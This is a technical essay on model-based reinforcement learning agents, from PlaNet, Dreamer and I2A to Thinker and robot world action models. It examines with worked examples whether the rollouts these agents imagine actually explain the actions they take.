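The student moves the king, but the teacher's main line supports the sacrifice. The analyst could force the search to start with the king move and show a sensible continuation, but this would give no reason to prefer that move, because the search ranks it below the sacrifice. Hiding the mate from the search reverses the teacher's choice but doesn't change the student's probabilities.

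The edited search now agrees with the student, but the student may still have used information about the mate. In one of the forgotten puzzles, a mate in two, Leela's network gave the right move a probability of only 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the link that carries information back from the third move, the probability fell to 1.0%, so the network was using information about the mating move even though it chose a different first move.

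The network and Stockfish also often disagree outside such puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues found that a 9-million-parameter version of their transformer chose Stockfish's top move in about 63% of test positions. Many of its other choices may have been nearly as good, but rerunning Stockfish would still have explained a different move from the one the network chose.

A rerun can still suggest what to test in the student. In the knight puzzle, the teacher's line points to h4, so an experimenter can patch that square in the student and compare the effect with that of patching other squares. If patching h4 lowers the probability of the knight move much more than patching the others does, that is evidence that the student used the rook move too.

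## Dreamer: a policy trained in imagination and explained with a world model

The chess networks learned from the results of searches. Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2019, learns directly from imagined rollouts and also acts without searching. Its predecessor, PlaNet, has a similar latent world model but compares rollouts before every action.

### How PlaNet plans each action

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, the Deep Planning Network, which controls simulated bodies, such as a two-jointed arm or a running cheetah, from camera images. Its latent state has a deterministic part, which carries information forward, and a random part, which allows for several possible futures. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and another predicts the reward. A decoder reconstructs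 the camera image, but only to help train the model.

PlaNet chooses actions with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that shares its name with the training loss. The planner starts with a normal distribution for each of the next 12 actions, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It samples 1,000 action sequences, runs each through the model once, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then fits new distributions to the best 100 sequences and samples again. After ten rounds, or 10,000 rollouts, it carries out the mean of the distribution for the first action. When the next image arrives, it starts again from a mean of 0.

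Suppose the planner tried only five sequences, whose first actions were −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5, with predicted returns of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 5. If it kept the best two, the new mean for the first action would be 1.15, and the next round would sample around that value. If an experimenter raised the first two predicted returns to 9 and 8, the new mean would be −0.8, and the search would move in the opposite direction.

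The action PlaNet carries out is an average, so it may not match the first action of any rollout. Averaging routes to the left and right of an obstacle can send the agent straight at it, just as averaging put the cart inside a wall. Further rounds may settle on one side, but this isn't guaranteed. Showing only the best rollout as the explanation would hide this problem.

PlaNet's scores fell on all six tasks when Hafner and colleagues replaced the ten rounds of search with a single choice of the best of 1,000 sequences. They also ran the planner with the exact simulator instead of the learned model. The effect of the model's errors depended on the task. With the simulator, the score for reaching a target with the arm rose from 832 to 964, while the score for the cheetah was almost the same (656, compared with 662 for the learned model).

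PlaNet is a decision-time planner. It has no policy network or value network that could learn from imagined rollouts. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) correctly classifies PlaNet under decision-time planning and Dreamer under background planning, but then states that both agents use their models to update a value function, which is true only of Dreamer.

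### How Dreamer trains its actor

Dreamer adds an actor and a critic to a similar world model. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from a latent state. Training repeats three steps. First, the agent acts in the real environment and stores the results in a replay buffer. Second, the world model learns from stored sequences. Third, the actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts that start from latent states in those sequences.

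The actor picks the actions in each imagined rollout, which contains no images, and the critic estimates the discounted reward that would follow the last step. Suppose a three-step rollout has predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the critic values its final state at 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The estimated return is 0.9² × 1 + 0.9³ × 5, or about 4.5. If the critic's estimate for the starting state was only 3, training makes the imagined actions more likely and moves that estimate towards 4.5.

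Zidan and colleagues describe the Dreamer agents as learning behaviours entirely through latent imagination. That is accurate for the actor, but the world model must still be trained on real experience, and the actor's improving behaviour determines much of that experience.

When the trained agent acts, it updates its latent state with the new image and feeds that state to the actor, which returns an action in one pass. The agent still uses the world model's encoder and memory to produce the actor's input, so damaging either would change the agent's behaviour. Deleting the reward predictor after training would not change how Dreamer acts, but PlaNet would have no way to rank its action sequences without one.

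### Rollouts from a model that has moved on

Dreamer's actor learned from a very large number of imagined rollouts, many of them produced by earlier versions of the world model. A rollout that an analyst generates now is post-hoc because the actor did not learn from it.

Suppose a robot arm can reach for an upper target or a lower one. For most of the actor's training, the world model predicted a reward of 4 for the upper target and 2 for the lower, so the actor learned to reach up. New data then corrected the upper prediction to 1, but training ended before the actor had practised much with the corrected model. Rollouts from the final model show a reward of 1 for reaching up and 2 for reaching down. They are accurate, but they make the agent's choice to reach up look senseless. A saved copy of the earlier model would show the prediction of 4 that led the actor to reach up.

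Saved copies also allow a causal test. An experimenter could load an earlier copy, lower the predicted reward for the upper target, continue training the actor, and see whether it learns to reach down. With PlaNet, the experimenter could make the same edit and see the result at the next decision.

### A reverse model for an agent that makes coffee

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) use a world model to explain DreamerV3 to people who can't retrain it. Their agent walks around a small grid, collects ingredients and makes coffee following an invented recipe. After training the agent, they move, block or remove an object, which makes the agent fail or waste time.

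A user might ask why the agent did not take some other action. The ordinary world model, which Singh and colleagues call the forward model, can predict the state that would have followed that action. They point out that the user still wouldn't know what would have led the agent to choose that action. They therefore add a reverse world model, which works backwards from the predicted next state and the user's preferred action to an earlier state.

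The reverse model trains alongside the forward one on the same replay data. The program takes a stored sequence, removes the rewards and episode-continuation markers, and reverses the order. It then shifts the actions by one place so that each image is paired with the action that led to it. For example, if the agent sees a cow, collects milk and then sees milk in its inventory, the reverse model's input is the last image and the action, and its target is the first image. The model produces a latent code for the earlier state, and a decoder turns this code into an image.

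Singh and colleagues present the image as showing the state in which the agent would have preferred the user's action. In their study of 70 people, those who saw such images identified the cause of the failure in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for those who saw only a video and snapshots.

### Would the agent have preferred the other action?

The reverse model learns Pr(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t), the probability of a state given the action taken in it and the state that followed. This describes what could have come before, not what would have made the agent choose the action.

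The reverse model could return the state the agent was actually in. That answer would be consistent with the dynamics, because the forward model started from that state when it predicted the result of the user's action. But the agent chose a different action in that state, which is why the user asked the question.

The actor's preferences do affect the reverse model indirectly, through the training data. By Bayes' rule,

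Pr(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t) ∝ d(s_t) · π(a_t | s_t) · Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where d(s_t) is how often the state occurs in the replay data, and π(a_t | s_t) is how often the agent took the action there. States in which the agent tended to take the action therefore get more weight, but so do states that it visited often.

Suppose the agent ends up next to a wall after the action "right". It may have moved there from the square on the left, or it may already have been there and pushed against the wall. It chooses "right" 90% of the time on the left square and 10% of the time next to the wall, but it has been next to the wall 20 times as often as on the left square. The weights are 1 × 0.9 and 20 × 0.1, so the reverse model should give a 69% probability that the agent was already next to the wall, even though it usually chooses a different action there.

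Testing the claim requires running the actor on the generated state and checking whether it picks the user's action. Singh and colleagues do not report doing this. The actor receives latent states from the forward model, including a summary of past observations, so an experimenter would need to pass the generated image through the forward model's encoder with a suitable history. The experimenter could then compare the probability of the user's action in the generated state with its probability in the real state and in other states from the replay data.

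The participants' success doesn't settle the question either. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents in unchanging kitchens, and the reverse model learned from the same data, so its images are likely to show objects in their usual places. A participant could find the missing object by comparing one of these images with the snapshot, regardless of what the actor would do in the imagined kitchen. An ordinary picture of the training kitchen might have helped just as much, but the comparison group did not receive one.

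### Changing one reward

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) proposes changing one part of an environment to test whether an agent uses what it learns there when making decisions elsewhere. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation, and the test is modelled on experiments with people and animals.

The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. At first, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, and the agent trains until it performs well. In the second phase, the reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to T1, in a zone it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward but never revisits the rest of the environment. The experimenters then place it elsewhere and see which goal it heads for.

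With a discount factor of 0.97, an agent 10 steps from T1 and 15 from T2 should at first value the two goals at 4 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.95 and 2 × 0.97¹⁵ = 1.27. After the change, the value of T1 falls to 0.74, so the agent should turn around. It can work this out without returning to the start if it combines the new reward with what it already knows about the route to T2.

In the third phase of the original test, the agent can train everywhere again. The experimenters regularly pause training and measure f, the fraction of test episodes in which the agent reaches T2 in time. The LoCA regret is the sum of (1 − f) × Δ, where Δ is the number of training steps between measurements. If f is 0, 0.5 and then 1 at intervals of 500 steps, the regret is 750. An ideal model-based agent has a regret of 0, because it heads for T2 from the start of the third phase.

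| Task and method | LoCA regret |
|---|---|
| Grid, learned model with full replanning | 0 |
| Grid, same model, updates only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| Grid, Sarsa (model-free) | 14,920 |
| Grid, Q-learning (model-free) | 39,520 |
| Mountain Car, MuZero | 2,240 |
| Mountain Car, Sarsa (model-free) | 7,300 |

In Mountain Car, a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. MuZero's figure comes from its best settings, and running 100 simulations per move instead of 50 barely changed its results. MuZero adapted faster than the model-free method but needed more experience than an ideal planner. PlaNet received no score because it could not learn the original task, which takes 80 to 120 steps. Van Seijen and colleagues did not test Dreamer.

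### Why planners kept heading for the old goal

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test so that an agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases. They adapted the arm task, with one target as T1 and another as T2, and tested PlaNet and DreamerV2. Both agents learned the first phase and failed the second.

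The cause was the data used to train their models. When the replay buffer kept everything, old rewards of 4 remained alongside the new rewards of 1, and the model overestimated the reward at T1. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, later found that DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 for T1, which is the average of an equal mixture of 4s and 1s and still higher than the 2 available at T2.

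Wan and colleagues also tried clearing the buffer when the reward changed. The prediction for T1 was then correct, but the network forgot the rewards elsewhere because it was training only on experience from near T1. With such a buffer, Dreamer's actor would also get little training in the places where it needed to change direction, because Dreamer's imagined rollouts start from stored states.

Too little planning doesn't explain PlaNet's failure. To make it reliable in the first phase, Wan and colleagues extended its horizon to 50 actions and gave it 25 rounds of 4,000 sequences, or 100,000 rollouts per decision. Adding more rollouts won't correct a wrong reward prediction that they all use. A rollout showing the wrong reward would still faithfully explain why PlaNet went to T1.

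MuZero has a different weakness. It uses a value network to score the ends of its rollouts, and that network trains partly on estimates that the program stored when it visited each state. During the second phase, the stored estimates outside the zone around T1 don't change, so they still reflect the old reward of 4. Wan and colleagues believe that this partly explains MuZero's poor result.

A model's predictions can also depend on the agent's old policy. Wan and colleagues tested a simple agent whose model predicted the agent's position two steps later but took only the first action as input. The prediction therefore assumed that the second action would follow the old policy, under which the agent headed for T1. The agent did as well as other model-based agents in the first phase but failed the second. In the grid experiments by van Seijen and colleagues, the regret was 1,680 with a one-step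 model, 24,870 with a two-step model of this kind and 34,770 with a five-step model.

### Replacing old rewards without losing the rest

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the buffer to delete the oldest sample that is close to the new one, whereas an ordinary buffer deletes its oldest sample overall when it is full. A separate network measures closeness, after learning early in training to give similar codes to states one action apart. New samples near T1 therefore replace old ones near T1, while samples of T2 remain.

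PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting individual moments would leave gaps. The program instead keeps the sequences and marks outdated rewards as missing, and the reward predictor ignores them. Both agents then passed the test with the arm. DreamerV2 also passed a harder version in which the targets moved between episodes.

Alver and colleagues changed the model as well. Their program groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward predictor. In the LoCA tasks, it found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When it detects an unfamiliar reward, it removes that group's old samples from training and retrains only the matching predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer both passed, and adapted much faster than they had with the modified buffer.

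These fixes are closely suited to the test. The rewards in the LoCA tasks fall into a few distinct groups, and reaching a target with the arm takes only about 25 actions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues considered only changes in reward and tasks that are easy to explore, and they warn that longer tasks may also require better planning. Alver and colleagues added a version in which the zone around T1 becomes slippery. But when their method for PlaNet and Dreamer detects a change, it freezes the part of the model that predicts movement. The agents could pass without learning that the zone is slippery, because T2 is the better goal from outside the zone whether or not it is.

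Dreamer's success also shows that an agent can pass without comparing rollouts when it acts. During the second phase, the corrected model generates new imagined rollouts, the actor trains on them, and the experimenters test the actor with its weights frozen. PlaNet can pass by replanning with the corrected model. An experimenter could tell the two apart by changing only the predicted reward for T1 and freezing all the other networks. PlaNet could turn towards T2 at its next decision, while Dreamer would keep heading for T1 until its actor had trained on new rollouts.

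## Imagination-augmented agents: rollouts read by a network

PlaNet ranks its rollouts by predicted reward, and Dreamer's actor receives no rollouts when it acts. A third option is to feed rollouts to the policy network as extra input. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) built such an agent, I2A, in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested it mainly on Sokoban. Its rollouts are conditioning rollouts, and they influence the move only through how the network has learned to use them.

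### One rollout for each action

I2A's world model takes the current image and an action and predicts the next image and reward. Weber and colleagues first trained it on games played by a partly trained model-free agent, then kept it fixed while the rest of I2A learned.

Before each move, the agent produces five rollouts, one starting with each action available in Sokoban. A small network called the rollout policy picks the later actions. It learns by distillation from the agent, with the same kind of cross-entropy loss as MuZero's prior, so the rollouts tend to continue as the agent would. But the rollout policy's only input is an image, while the agent also uses the rollouts, so the imagined moves can include mistakes that the agent would avoid.

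An encoder then processes each rollout from the last step to the first, the order in which a planner passes values back along a path. Weber and colleagues found that the direction made little difference. The encoder turns each rollout into 512 numbers, and the agent joins the results from all five rollouts into one list of 2,560.

A separate model-free path processes the real image without rollouts. The final layers combine its output with the 2,560 numbers to produce the action probabilities and an estimate of the return. Training adjusts the encoder, the model-free path and the final layers to increase the real reward. It does not require the encoder to add up predicted rewards or treat a predicted image as a forecast. The network could learn to ignore the rollouts if they were useless.

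### Gains from rollouts and gains from the architecture

With five-step rollouts, I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels. A standard model-free agent solved under 60%, and a larger one, with slightly more parameters than I2A, solved 70%. With rollouts of 15 steps, I2A solved over 90%, but it ran much more slowly. The best agents needed about 50 steps to finish a level, but five steps are enough to show some irreversible mistakes, such as pushing a box against a wall.

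I2A also does more computation per move than the standard agent, so Weber and colleagues trained a control whose world model returns the image it receives. This copy-model agent matches I2A in architecture, number of trainable parameters and amount of computation, but its rollouts only repeat the current board. It did far worse than I2A in Sokoban.

The copy-model control matters even more in MiniPacman, a small maze game with ghosts, food and power pills. Weber and colleagues defined five tasks that differ mainly in which events earn or lose points.

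| Task | I2A | Copy-model agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 859 | 919 | 192 |
| Hunt | 334 | 33 | −35 |
| Ambush | 294 | −30 | −40 |
| Rush | 214 | 178 | 1.3 |
| Avoid | 23 | 3 | −16 |

In the regular task, I2A scored more than four times as much as the standard agent, but the copy-model agent scored even higher. I2A's gain therefore came from its architecture, and a reader who compared it only with the standard agent would have wrongly credited the imagined futures. In Hunt and Ambush, where the agent has to catch ghosts, I2A scored much higher than the standard agent, while the copy-model agent scored only slightly higher.

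### A faulty model

Weber and colleagues then gave I2A a smaller and much worse world model for Sokoban. Its errors accumulated over the five steps, so boxes disappeared or appeared twice. I2A still finished slightly ahead of the agent with the good model. They attributed this lead to random initialisation, but could not rule out that the noise helped training.

For comparison, they trained an agent that selects actions by the returns of its rollouts. It adds the predicted rewards along each rollout to a learned value for the final state, then favours the actions with the highest totals. (The paper's formula has a minus sign that would favour the lowest totals if the temperature were positive, presumably a slip.) This agent did about as well as the standard model-free agent with the accurate model, but its performance collapsed with the faulty one.

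Weber and colleagues conclude that the encoder lets I2A cope with bad predictions, perhaps by using the early steps of a rollout and ignoring the later ones. The experiment does not isolate the encoder's effect, because the return-based agent lacked both the encoder and a model-free path. That agent's curves also come from a single training run, whereas most of the others average the best three runs.

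However, the model-free path alone is unlikely to explain I2A's result. The standard agent is essentially just that path, and it solved under 60% of levels. An I2A that did not use the faulty rollouts should have performed about as well as the standard or copy-model agent. I2A therefore probably got useful information from the rollouts despite their visible errors.

Another variant had a world model that predicted images but no rewards. It learned more slowly, but after 3 billion steps it solved close to 80% of levels, a rate the standard agent never reached. It had no predicted rewards to add up, but it may still have estimated something like a return from the images, since they show when a box reaches a target.

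These results show that the rollouts affect I2A's behaviour, but that the network might not use the same information from a rollout that a person sees in it.

### A rollout that ends badly

Suppose a simplified agent of this kind can go up or right. In its rollout for up, a box reaches a target at step 2, but another box is stuck in a corner at step 5. The model-free path gives up a score of 0 and right a score of 1, so without the rollouts, the softmax probability of up is 27%.

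The network has learned to add 2 to an action's score if its rollout puts a box on a target within two steps, and to subtract 0.2 if the last image shows a stuck box. The penalty is small because the world model often misplaces boxes by step 5, so most of the dead ends it predicted in training were false. The rollout for right doesn't change that action's score. Up now scores 1.8, and its probability rises to 69%, even though its rollout ends in an unsolvable position.

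The ending could even count in favour of the move. Suppose the faulty model tends to draw an extra box in a corner after exactly the pushes that open the way to the targets. False dead ends would then accompany good moves, and the network might learn to add 0.5 for them, which would make the probability of up 82%.

A planner that compares returns would treat the same rollout differently. With the usual Sokoban rewards, five steps cost 0.5 and the box on the target earns 1. If the stuck position has a value of −3, the total for up is −2.5 (ignoring discounting). If the total for right is 4.5, the planner goes right. An experimenter who removes the stuck box from the last image, and so raises the value of that position to 6, gets these results:

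| How the agent uses the rollout | With the dead end | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compares returns | Goes right | Goes up |
| Network subtracts 0.2 for a dead end | Up, 69% | Up, 73% |
| Network adds 0.5 for a dead end | Up, 82% | Up, 73% |

Neither network in the example supports the conclusion that the agent was reckless or expected to get stuck, though someone who watched the original rollout and then saw the agent go up might think so. This would be harder to check in the real I2A, because the encoder has no separate weight for a stuck box and the final layers mix all five codes.

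### What the network used for one move

An experimenter can test whether a trained I2A ignores late steps by editing its rollouts and leaving the real image alone. The experimenter could replace steps 4 and 5 of a rollout with those from another position, then do the same with steps 1 and 2. If only the second replacement changes the action probabilities, the result supports the explanation by Weber and colleagues. The replacements should come from the same world model, so that their errors resemble those the encoder was trained on.

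Swapping the rollouts for up and right would show whether the network treats each rollout as the result of its first action. To test the influence of one object, the experimenter could remove a box from an imagined image and compare the effect with that of removing a piece of floor. Replacing all five rollouts at many positions would show how often the rollouts change the preferred move.

Weber and colleagues made none of these measurements. They trained each control agent separately, so their scores show that informative rollouts help an agent learn to play better, but not which part of which rollout influenced a given move.

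In another of their experiments, the ending of a rollout did decide the agent's actions. A trained I2A played whole levels inside a nearly perfect world model, and if an imagined game succeeded, the agent carried out the moves from that game. With up to ten retries, it solved 95% of levels instead of 87%, using about 4,000 model steps per level. A tree search needed about 100,000 to reach 95%. The complete imagined games are action-selecting rollouts, although the agent still used five-step conditioning rollouts within them.

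The agent solved 83% of levels on its first imagined attempt, fewer than in the real game. Weber and colleagues explain that the model is visually almost perfect but not equivalent to the game.

### Learning what to imagine

In I2A, the agent learns how to use its rollouts, but a fixed procedure determines which ones it gets. In *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) let training shape the rollouts as well. They worked with the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and gave the network latent states instead of images. This took less computation, and the agents played better than a version given rendered images. As with MuZero, any images decoded from the latent states would play no part in the decision.

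Buesing and colleagues' "learning-to-query" agent trains its rollout policy to produce rollouts that help the agent earn reward. To make this possible, they feed the world model the probabilities of all the actions instead of a single sampled action. The model may therefore predict a rollout step from a mixture such as 60% left and 40% right, which is not a move the agent can make. The model learned only from single actions, so its predictions for mixtures may not be sensible. Buesing and colleagues tried adding a penalty that pushes the probabilities towards a single action.

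This agent narrowly outperformed one with a distilled rollout policy, which beat one whose rollouts used random moves. The random version was still a strong player. An agent can therefore benefit from rollouts that do not show what it is likely to do.

Buesing and colleagues also describe a "modulation" agent that learns which outcomes to imagine. In Ms. Pac-Man, it might benefit from imagining unusually hostile ghosts, or rare and even impossible events, if these lead it to safer moves. A rollout could then affect the agent's action even though it is a forecast the agent has learned to distort. If a user asked why Ms. Pac-Man turned back and was shown a rollout of four ghosts closing in, the rollout might accurately show the network's input but greatly overstate the danger.

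The ordinary agents also scored much higher with deterministic world models than with models that represented uncertainty, even though the deterministic models predicted the game less accurately. Buesing and colleagues suggest that five random rollouts per move varied too much for the network to learn from.

### Learning when to imagine

The agents described so far produce the same number of rollouts before every move. Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, built a planner with a component called the manager, which chooses between acting and imagining. If it chooses to imagine, another component proposes an action, and the world model predicts the result. A memory adds the result to a summary of the plan so far, which influences later imagined and real actions. In the fullest version, the manager can also choose which earlier state to imagine from,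 so the rollouts form a tree.

In the test task, the planner had to steer a spaceship to its mothership by firing its thrusters among five planets, whose gravity bends its path. The more imagined actions it was allowed, the better it did. Agents that could build trees of imagined actions did better than those that could only extend a single chain, which in turn did better than agents that only tried out single actions from the present state. Even the agents with no imagined actions had used the world model in training to improve their policy, so the others' advantage came from also using it before acting.

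Pascanu and colleagues then penalized the manager for each imagined step. As the penalty rose, the agent imagined less and its flights got worse, until at high penalties it acted without imagining at all. In those cases, the record of the manager's choices shows that no rollout contributed to the action. A path to the mothership generated afterwards would be post-hoc, even though the same agent might use rollouts when the penalty is lower.

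### Thinker: choosing each step of the search

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gave an agent control over a search in a learned model of Sokoban. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps. At each one, it chooses an action for the world model and decides whether to continue from the result or return to the present position. It has to return after five steps in a row, because the model may be unreliable further ahead. A standard model-free algorithm trains all these choices, including the real move, using real rewards.

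The network receives the model's internal state and a summary of the search, which includes each action's visit count and its mean and highest returns so far. The world model also predicts images, which its value estimator takes as input. Editing an imagined image could therefore change the summary and then the move, unlike editing a decoded picture from MuZero. But the estimator also uses the starting position and the imagined actions, so it can learn to ignore bad images.

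After 50 million frames, Thinker solved 95% of levels, compared with 57% for the same learning algorithm without a world model and 43% for I2A. When Chung and colleagues replaced Thinker's imagined actions with random ones during training, performance fell sharply. They also varied the number of imagined steps in a trained agent and found that planning still improved its play considerably. This second test is better evidence that the finished agent uses its rollouts than a comparison between separately trained agents, although it doesn't show what the agent takes from them.

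The real move was usually the action with the highest visit count or the highest returns, and an action's highest return in any rollout predicted the move best. Since these figures tend to rise together, this doesn't show which one the network uses. An experimenter could find out by raising one action's highest return in the summary without changing its mean return or visit count.

Thinker also often returned to the present position after imagining a poor result, such as a box getting permanently stuck. A rollout that ends badly may therefore be a plan the agent abandoned. Showing it to a user without the other rollouts would be misleading, particularly if the agent's real action is the same as the rollout's first action.

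A network can also rely too heavily on the planning input. Chung and colleagues trained an agent that took no imagined steps but still received the summary, which included a value estimate for the current position. This agent did worse than one without a world model. Hiding the summary 20% of the time restored its performance. They speculate that the agent had relied on the supplied estimate and neglected the board.

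Chung and colleagues also included MuZero and Thinker in their study predicting the Sokoban network's next five moves. For MuZero, giving the predictor the most visited rollout raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Thinker's rollouts and summaries gave a similar improvement. The rollouts therefore help predict what the agent will do, but the predictor may have relied on details that the agent did not use.

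### Replacing the imagined frames in a trained agent

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) comes closer to the tests that Weber and colleagues left out. It introduces Agima, a descendant of I2A with 14 billion parameters that generates both text and images. The same model proposes a move, draws the expected result, and uses the drawing to choose the next move. It first learned from examples with two boxes, then played Sokoban levels with four, where it saw the real board only once every five moves.

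The experimenters replaced the imagined frames in the trained model without changing its weights. They did the same in Pacman, a maze, and PushT, in which the agent pushes an object into place.

| Frames given to the model | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| The last real frame, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
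| The true results of its moves | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

Grey images may disrupt the model because they are strange. A repeated real frame looks ordinary but implies that the previous moves had no effect, so the model continues from the wrong position. The true frames are the most informative replacement because the model had learned from frames like them. They more than doubled its success in Pacman and PushT, which is good evidence that the content of the frames matters.

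In this test, the model follows a single imagined path and uses the frames to keep track of where its moves have led. The results don't show that it compares possible futures. They are success rates for whole episodes, so they also don't show what changed a particular move.

Other versions of Agima do compare complete plans. They first learned from examples containing either one imagined plan or a comparison of two. The experimenters then trained them further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for solving the level. After this, the model imagined one plan, judged the predicted result, and produced another only if the first seemed to fail. The first plan had failed in every case where the model produced a second, compared with 32% of such cases before reinforcement learning.

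This pattern suggests that the predicted ending now determines whether the model keeps searching. An experimenter could test this by redrawing the final frame of a failed plan as a solved board before the model writes its judgement. If the model then carried out the plan without imagining another, the rollout's ending would have affected its decision as a viewer would expect.

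## Robots that generate the future before they move

World action models use conditioning rollouts, like those of I2A and Agima, to control robots. Engineers further train a video-generating network on recorded robot demonstrations so that it also outputs motor commands. Many of these robots generate a short clip of the next few seconds before they move. Whether the clip influences the movement depends on how the engineers connected the video and motor outputs, so a person who takes the clip for the robot's plan may be mistaken.

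### Video and actions from noise

Many of these models generate video and actions by flow matching. Training mixes a real example y with random noise ε to get y_t = (1 − t)y + tε, and the network learns to predict the difference ε − y. If y = 2 and ε = −1, the halfway mixture (t = 0.5) is 0.5 and the difference is −3. Subtracting half of −3 from 0.5 recovers y = 2. To generate a sample, the network starts from pure noise (t = 1) and removes it in several steps. The same procedure works for latent video frames and for an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot carries out before it generates the next one.

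Robot models combine video and actions in three main ways. In the joint design, the network removes noise from the video and the actions together, and each can influence the other. In the video-first design, the network finishes the video, and a second network works out which actions would produce it, a step called inverse dynamics. In the third design, the network learns to predict video during training but outputs only actions when the robot is running.

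The first two designs are often described by the equation

p(a | o) = ∫ p(v | o) p(a | o, v) dv,

where o is the robot's observation (including its instruction), v is a possible future video and a is an action chunk. In words, the probability of an action is its average probability over all the futures the model might imagine, with likelier futures counting for more.

Suppose a robot has to lift a mug. Before moving, it generates a video of the lift, which shows it gripping the handle 70% of the time and the rim 30% of the time. It turns its wrist with probability 0.9 after a handle video and 0.2 after a rim video, so the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. On each attempt, the robot generates one video and acts on it without computing this average, so the probability is either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the video.

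A policy that generates no video could output 0.69 directly. The equation also holds for a policy that generates a video and ignores it, with a probability of 0.69 after either video. Writing a policy in this form therefore doesn't show that the video affects the action. The equation also doesn't include a comparison of futures, because the robot acts on whichever one it generates.

### Fast-WAM: training on video and acting without it

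In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots need the video when they act. They built all three designs from the same 5-billion-parameter video generator and a 1-billion-parameter action network. The third design, Fast-WAM, is trained on the sum of an action error and a weighted video error, so learning to predict video shapes the features that the action network uses. The action network can read the features of the current frame but never those of future frames. When the robot runs, the program leaves out the future frames and processes the current one in a single pass.

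A fourth version had the same architecture as Fast-WAM but was trained without the video error. The researchers tested all four on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of about 50 two-armed tasks, and LIBERO, a set of simulated one-armed tasks.

| Version | Future video when acting | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Generated with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
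| Video first | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping video generation at run time made little difference to the averages, but removing video from training lowered the result on RoboTwin by 8 percentage points. Results were similar when a real robot folded towels, where the version trained without video succeeded only 10% of the time, far below the other three. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, compared with 810 for the video-first version.

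Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be valuable mainly during training. The scores on these benchmarks support that conclusion, but versions with similar averages performed differently on individual tasks. Fast-WAM succeeded 90% of the time at pressing a stapler in uncluttered scenes, while the joint and video-first versions succeeded 52% and 50% of the time. At moving a stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 85% and 89% for the other two. Generating video may have helped with some tasks and hurt with others, though differences between separate training runs could also produce such gaps.

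An engineer could still get a video from Fast-WAM by putting the future frames back in. The action network can't read them, so the video would be a post-hoc rollout, even though the robot's own network generated it.

### The same design on unfamiliar tasks

Fast-WAM was tested on the same tasks it was trained on. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) trained the same design on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations from 564 scenes, and tested it in environments that were not in its training data. They compared it with a video-first policy built on the same video generator. In simulation, the robot had to put a cube in a bowl, a can in a mug and a banana in a bin. A real robot had to put three blocks in a bowl, take a pen out of a cup and fold a towel.

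| Test | Fast-WAM design | Video first |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO with altered objects, positions or instructions | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| New environments after DROID training, simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| New environments after DROID training, real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The gap widens as the test moves away from the training data. In an altered LIBERO test with a bowl 1.5 times its usual size, the video-first policy succeeded 60.8% of the time, versus 44.4% for Fast-WAM. The video-first policy's generated video correctly showed the gripper meeting the larger bowl. On the real robot, Fast-WAM put at least one block in the bowl in 80% of attempts but never all three. It sometimes handled the wrong object or did not try again after missing the right one.

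The two policies in the DROID test also differed in their training. The video-first policy trained in two stages, with the video network frozen while the action network trained, whereas Fast-WAM trained both together. This doesn't explain the gap, because a two-stage version of Fast-WAM did even worse, with 1.7% in simulation. Part of the gap may come from a setting the video-first policy used to make its generated video follow the instruction more closely. Fast-WAM has no equivalent, and since some of its failures involved the wrong object, a similar boost to the instruction might have helped it.

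Kapoor and colleagues point out that the video network, which had learned from far more varied footage than the robot demonstrations, could predict plausible futures in the new environments. The video-first policy benefited from this. Fast-WAM's action network had to map features of the current frame directly to commands, which it had learned to do only from demonstrations.

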